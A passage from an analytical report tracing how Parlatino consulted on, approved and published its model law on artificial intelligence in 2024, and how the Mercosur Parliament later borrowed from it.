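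Nelsy Lizarazo then asked whether it was possible to send contributions and suggestions on the law. She was the general coordinator of the Latin American Campaign for the Right to Education (CLADE), a network of civil-society organisations in 18 countries. Charbonet proposed accepting contributions and suggestions from anyone until 1 September, and the committee agreed unanimously. Acosta Brítez's report gives the same account, but it repeats the minutes almost word for word and so adds little independent support.

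This was the closest Parlatino came to a public consultation. It gave people 59 days, longer than the legislators had received in the spring. But CLADE was there to sign a cooperation agreement and talk about education, and comments were opened only because its coordinator happened to ask. The minutes record no public announcement, address for submissions or person responsible for answering them. An organisation with no one in the room would have had trouble learning that it could comment. It is unknown whether CLADE itself sent comments.

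The minutes show no industry input on the draft either. One of the nine contributors, María Fernanda González, had founded a company, but Parlatino does not say that she spoke for it or for the industry. Acosta Brítez mentions a presentation at the July meeting by the South Korean company Dot Incorporation on devices for people with visual disabilities, but she does not connect it with the law. The firms that would have to explain their algorithms under Article 5, such as banks and software suppliers, do not appear among the invited guests in March or July.

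The committee met again on 2 December, three days before the Assembly's vote. According to Parlatino, López Cabrera gave a lecture on AI that included the model law. Members asked about iris scanning and talked about chess and students' use of ChatGPT, but nobody discussed a provision of the law or reported on comments received by 1 September. Jiménez Barros explained that several of the committee's recent laws had a glossary because they dealt with technologies whose uses were still unknown. The AI law has no glossary, and nobody suggested adding one.

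### Presentations to the Inter-Parliamentary Union

Parlatino also planned to take the law to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments. On 7 March Charbonet said Parlatino would present it as one of its contributions to the IPU's 148th Assembly in Geneva later that month. The IPU's *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en la democracia, los derechos humanos* (2024) announced two sessions on AI at the Assembly for 25 March, including a debate on a future IPU resolution.

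There is no confirmation that Parlatino presented the law at that Assembly. In a memorandum on the resolution, the IPU (2024) names two presenters in the debate, one from the International Telecommunication Union and one from UNESCO. Parlatino may have introduced the law elsewhere at the Assembly. If it did, other parliaments saw the draft while Parlatino's own members still had five weeks to comment on it.

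The evidence is much better for the 149th Assembly, also in Geneva. On 14 October 2024 the president of Parlatino told the Assembly about both the July declaration and the model law. *Palabras del Presidente del PARLATINO, Diputado Rolando González Patricio* (González Patricio, 2024) describes the law as recommending fair and inclusive ways to gain the benefits of AI and reduce its risks, and as taking account of UNESCO's recommendation. When the president recalled his speech to the March Assembly, he mentioned only peace and security.

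He asked the IPU to create a group of AI experts. The group would help parliaments with oversight and legislation, and report regularly on new technologies and their possible effects on international security and disarmament. He did not ask the other parliaments for comments on the law, and the September deadline had already passed.

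## Approval by the plenary, publication and later use

A finished model law should have four dates: when the committee endorsed it, when the Board sent it to the Assembly, when the Assembly approved it and when Parlatino published it. For the AI law, only the date of the Assembly's approval is firm, and it comes from Parlatino's own minutes.

| Step | Date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement by the Education Committee | Unclear | No vote on the whole text under the items on the AI law in March, July or December 2024 |
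| Decision by the Board | Probably September or December 2024 | The Board's meeting dates and Charbonet's report of July 2024 |
| Approval by the Assembly | 5 December 2024 | The Assembly's minutes |
| Publication | Unknown, but after 13 March 2024 | A source cited in the published text |

### The committee's endorsement

The committee's agenda for 7 March 2024 listed only "progress" (*avances*) on the law, and the discussion ended with the comment deadline of 30 April, not with a vote. Yet according to Parlatino, Charbonet and Jiménez Barros reminded members later in the meeting that the law was already due to go before the Bureau and the Board. They may have taken the lack of objections as an endorsement. The Regulation leaves some room for this, since it requires a report of the vote only where there was no consensus.

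The meeting of 4 July is a better candidate, because its agenda included "approval" of the law. But Parlatino recorded no vote on the AI law there. In the same half hour, Charbonet asked the committee to ratify its approval of the cultural feasibility law, and Parlatino recorded a unanimous vote on that, so its staff would presumably have recorded a vote on the AI law too. It would also have been odd for the committee to approve a text and then invite everyone to suggest changes to it.

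Charbonet did not treat the law as finished. The next morning he told a meeting of committee officers, recorded in Parlatino's *Reunión de Directiva de Comisiones* (2024), that his committee would keep working on it in the second half of the year. At the same meeting Mariano Tucci of Uruguay, who chaired the agriculture committee, announced two model laws for the December Assembly, but Charbonet made no such announcement about the AI law. He said his committee should next meet at the end of the year, in the week of Parlatino's anniversary events. The committee therefore had no meeting planned between the second comment deadline, 1 September, and the week of the Assembly, so the drafters and the committee's officers probably handled any revision in that period.

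The committee met on 2 December, and Parlatino's *XLI Reunión de la Comisión de Educación, Cultura, Ciencia, Tecnología y Comunicación* (2024) contains no vote on the AI law. Charbonet and Jiménez Barros reviewed the main model laws that the committee had approved and named those on science, neurorights and science-based legislation, and the office of the future. They did not name the AI law, although their list ends with "among others". Members approved the report without comment. Charbonet then proposed five topics for 2025, and AI was not one of them, as one would expect if he now considered the law finished. The committee probably endorsed the AI law tacitly between July and December.

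### The Board's decision

González Patricio told the Assembly that the Board met in March, September and December 2024. March is the least likely date for its approval of the AI law. Charbonet later told his committee that at the Board meeting on 8 March a legislator had asked to delay the cultural feasibility law, to check that it would not harm the region's cultural diversity. He did not mention any decision on the AI law. Members still had more than seven weeks to comment on the AI draft at that point, and the drafters then changed it. It seems more likely that the Board postponed the item or did not reach it.

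September would fit the comment deadline, as the Board could have considered a revised text soon after 1 September. December is also plausible, since speakers at the Assembly indicated that the Board met on 3 December, 4 December or both, just before the plenary vote.

The best evidence that the Board approved the law is a remark by González Patricio on 5 December. He told the Assembly that the Bureau had analysed "all the projects" and that the Board had approved them *ad referendum*, meaning subject to the Assembly's confirmation. But Parlatino's minutes record this remark under resolutions and declarations, after the votes on the model laws, so he may not have been referring to the AI law. The size of the Board's majority is unknown, so it is unclear whether the vote would have met the stricter two-thirds rule of 2008.

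Turnover in the Secretariat of Committees may explain some of the gaps. The Secretariat helps decide whether to send a draft to the Board, and in July 2024 both legislators who ran it were leaving. González Patricio warned the committee officers that this would cause difficulty. By December the Secretariat had a new deputy head, the Panamanian deputy Didiano Pinilla, but the Assembly's attendance list shows nobody in the top post. The Assembly filled that post with the Mexican deputy Nancy Sánchez Arredondo on the same morning it approved the AI law.

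### The vote on 5 December

The 38th Ordinary Assembly was also Parlatino's 60th anniversary celebration, and speeches and tributes took up most of its first day. AI came up briefly. González Patricio mentioned the model law as an example of cooperation with UNESCO, and Rodolfo Guido Eiben of the Mercosur Parliament said that AI had become very useful but that failing to regulate it was dangerous.

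The second day began with the accounts and the budget. Then the Dominican deputy Otoniel Tejeda asked the Assembly to bring forward the election of the Bureau, because several of those present had to travel and would probably miss it at the scheduled time. The Assembly agreed. The vote on the AI law came after the election and a report on migration, so some delegates may well have left by then.

The Assembly probably still had a quorum after they left. The attendance list has 18 delegations, but Nicaragua's is doubtful because the only person listed for it, Esdras Medina, was a Peruvian congressman. Parlatino has 23 member parliaments, according to the minutes of its March 2026 Assembly, so the 2016 Regulation requires at least 12. Starting from 17, six whole delegations would have had to leave for the number to fall below that. The quorum also depends on the number of accredited votes, which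 the December 2024 minutes do not give. In March 2026 the Secretary General reported 160 accredited votes, which makes the threshold 81.

Charbonet presented the law and the Assembly approved it unanimously, according to the two sentences about the decision in Parlatino's minutes. The minutes contain no debate, no motion to skip the debate and no vote count, although the Regulation requires someone to announce the numbers, but they are only a summary. The Secretariat keeps a video of the session, which should show whether delegations voted one by one in alphabetical order or the chair just asked if anyone objected.

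The vote is fairly good evidence that nobody present openly opposed the law, since the minutes do record dissent from another vote earlier that morning. They name three Chilean deputies, Andrés Longton, Sara Concha and Juan Antonio Coloma, who voted against the list of candidates for the Bureau. Concha had also asked for children's rights to be included in Article 5. If she was still in the room, she either accepted the text without her amendment or had a version that included it.

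The unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that delegates had studied the law or agreed with its contents. That morning the Assembly also unanimously approved four other model laws (on agri-food cooperatives, agroecology, parental responsibility and racism), a resolution and several declarations. One declaration was on "unilateral coercive measures", Parlatino's usual term for sanctions that one state imposes on another. It passed a day after Chilean legislators had asked for the suspension of Venezuela's parliament. Since the region was divided on these matters, one might have expected at least one vote against.

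The Assembly also had little time. It closed at noon, 45 minutes early, so if it started on time at nine, it had three hours for all its business, including the budget and the election. One five-minute speech on each of the AI law's thirteen articles would have taken over an hour. Delegates had little reason to insist on such speeches, because the law would not bind their parliaments.

The minutes mistakenly date the closing to "Thursday 5 December 2025", as 5 December was a Thursday in 2024 and a Friday in 2025. In March 2026 González Patricio also placed the previous Assembly in December 2024.

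### Which text is official

The text on Parlatino's website has no approval date, and it is unclear whether it is the version the Assembly approved. The word *Proyecto* (draft) in Article 4 proves little, since model laws were still reaching the Assembly under the title "Proyecto de Ley Modelo" in March 2026. The word could have been left over from the version given to delegates.

The missing amendment on children's rights is a more serious problem. Its absence suggests that the website's version dates from the spring of 2024, before the committee's meeting of 4 July. But this version also lacks the paragraph 7.5 on children that Concha cited at that meeting. If she was reading the draft that was current at the time and it contained such a paragraph, someone edited the law after the meeting and left her amendment out. If she had an older draft, or the paragraph number is wrong, the website's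 version could predate the meeting.

Parlatino could easily resolve this by checking the copy of the AI law that delegates voted on, which has the best claim to be the official text. According to the Assembly's minutes, the Secretariat keeps all the documents it distributed before and during the session. If Article 5 in that copy includes children's rights, the website has the wrong version. If not, the drafters or staff lost the amendment before the vote, and the Assembly approved a text that did not reflect the committee's decision.

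A posting error would not be surprising, because Parlatino has put two versions of the committee's December 2024 minutes on its website. In the agenda of one, Parlatino (2024) lists Charbonet as acting president. The other lists him as first vice-president and still shows a margin comment in which a colleague asks "Alfredo", presumably Jiménez Barros, to make that correction. The same minutes date the committee's 3 December visit to 2025.

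The versions of the AI law may differ by only one entry in a list of rights. But if the website has an earlier version, that version could also lack changes made in response to comments received by 1 September. A national parliament that wants to cite or adapt the law should ask the Secretariat for the text distributed at the Assembly.

### Use by the Mercosur Parliament

The clearest documented use of the law is in a recommendation from the parliament of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Parlamento del MERCOSUR's *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), dated 27 April, is addressed to the Common Market Council, the bloc's main decision-making body. It cites Parlatino's model law as the source of a list of five ethical challenges: bias, opaque decisions, privacy, effects on employment, and responsibility for what autonomous systems do.

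The recommendation credits the list to Parlatino alone, although it comes from Pablo Huet's post on the blog of OpenWebinars, a training company. The list therefore now appears to have the authority of a regional parliament. The Mercosur Parliament copied most of the list word for word but changed the entry on privacy, replacing a call to use personal data ethically with a call to ensure that people provide their data voluntarily and knowingly.

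It also seems to have borrowed from the model law's articles:

- Article 6 of the model law leaves each country to define its competent authority "in accordance with its constitutional and institutional structure". Article 5.2 of the recommendation contains the same sentence, with "Member State" in place of "country".
- Article 1 of both texts has the aim of giving countries a basic reference for legislating on AI.
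- Paragraph 7.4 of both texts is about teaching AI, and ends by placing that teaching within the principles and rights of the document.

Copying is by far the most likely explanation for the similar wording, because the recommendation cites the model law by name and its sentence on the competent authority is nearly identical. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, since official texts on AI resemble each other. The evidence of copying is weaker for the ten UNESCO principles in both texts, because Parlamento del MERCOSUR cites UNESCO directly and adds a sentence or two of explanation to each principle.

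The Mercosur Parliament took little else. It wrote its own definition of AI instead of using Girardi's, and it left out the long list of digital rights from the Universidad de Deusto. It also went further than Parlatino in several places. The recommendation calls for monitoring AI systems throughout their life cycle and evaluating them in proportion to their risks. It also calls for humans to make the final decision on diagnoses and medical treatment, and for states to support workers who may lose their jobs to automation. Parlatino's law has no specific rule for medicine and no article on retraining workers.

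The two parliaments were in regular contact. A Mercosur delegation attended the December 2024 Assembly, and Rodrigo Gamarra, who signed the recommendation as president of the Mercosur Parliament, attended Parlatino's Assembly a month before the recommendation's date. The Mercosur Parliament may have learned of the model law this way, although its members could also have found it online. The recommendation is a request from one regional body to another and does not show that any country has changed its law.

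### Evidence of influence on national laws

The agenda of the March 2026 Assembly listed four new draft model laws, an addendum on organised crime and a declaration on cybersecurity, but no item on the AI law. This is weak evidence about whether the law has been used, since an Assembly does not need to return to a law it has already approved.

A national bill would be good evidence of the model law's influence if it cited the law or reproduced something peculiar to it, such as the four rights the drafters added to the Deusto list. A bill that only set up an authority, adopted UNESCO's principles or allowed people to appeal to a human would not be good evidence, because those provisions could have come from other sources.

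In March 2024, nine months before the Assembly's vote, Rodrigo Goñi told Parlatino's committees that all of Uruguay's parties were already working on rules for AI, and the Venezuelan deputy Julio García Zerpa said that his parliament's office of the future was studying the ethical regulation of AI. Goñi was also one of the model law's nine contributors, so if a Uruguayan bill resembled it, Parlatino could have taken the ideas from Uruguay rather than the reverse.
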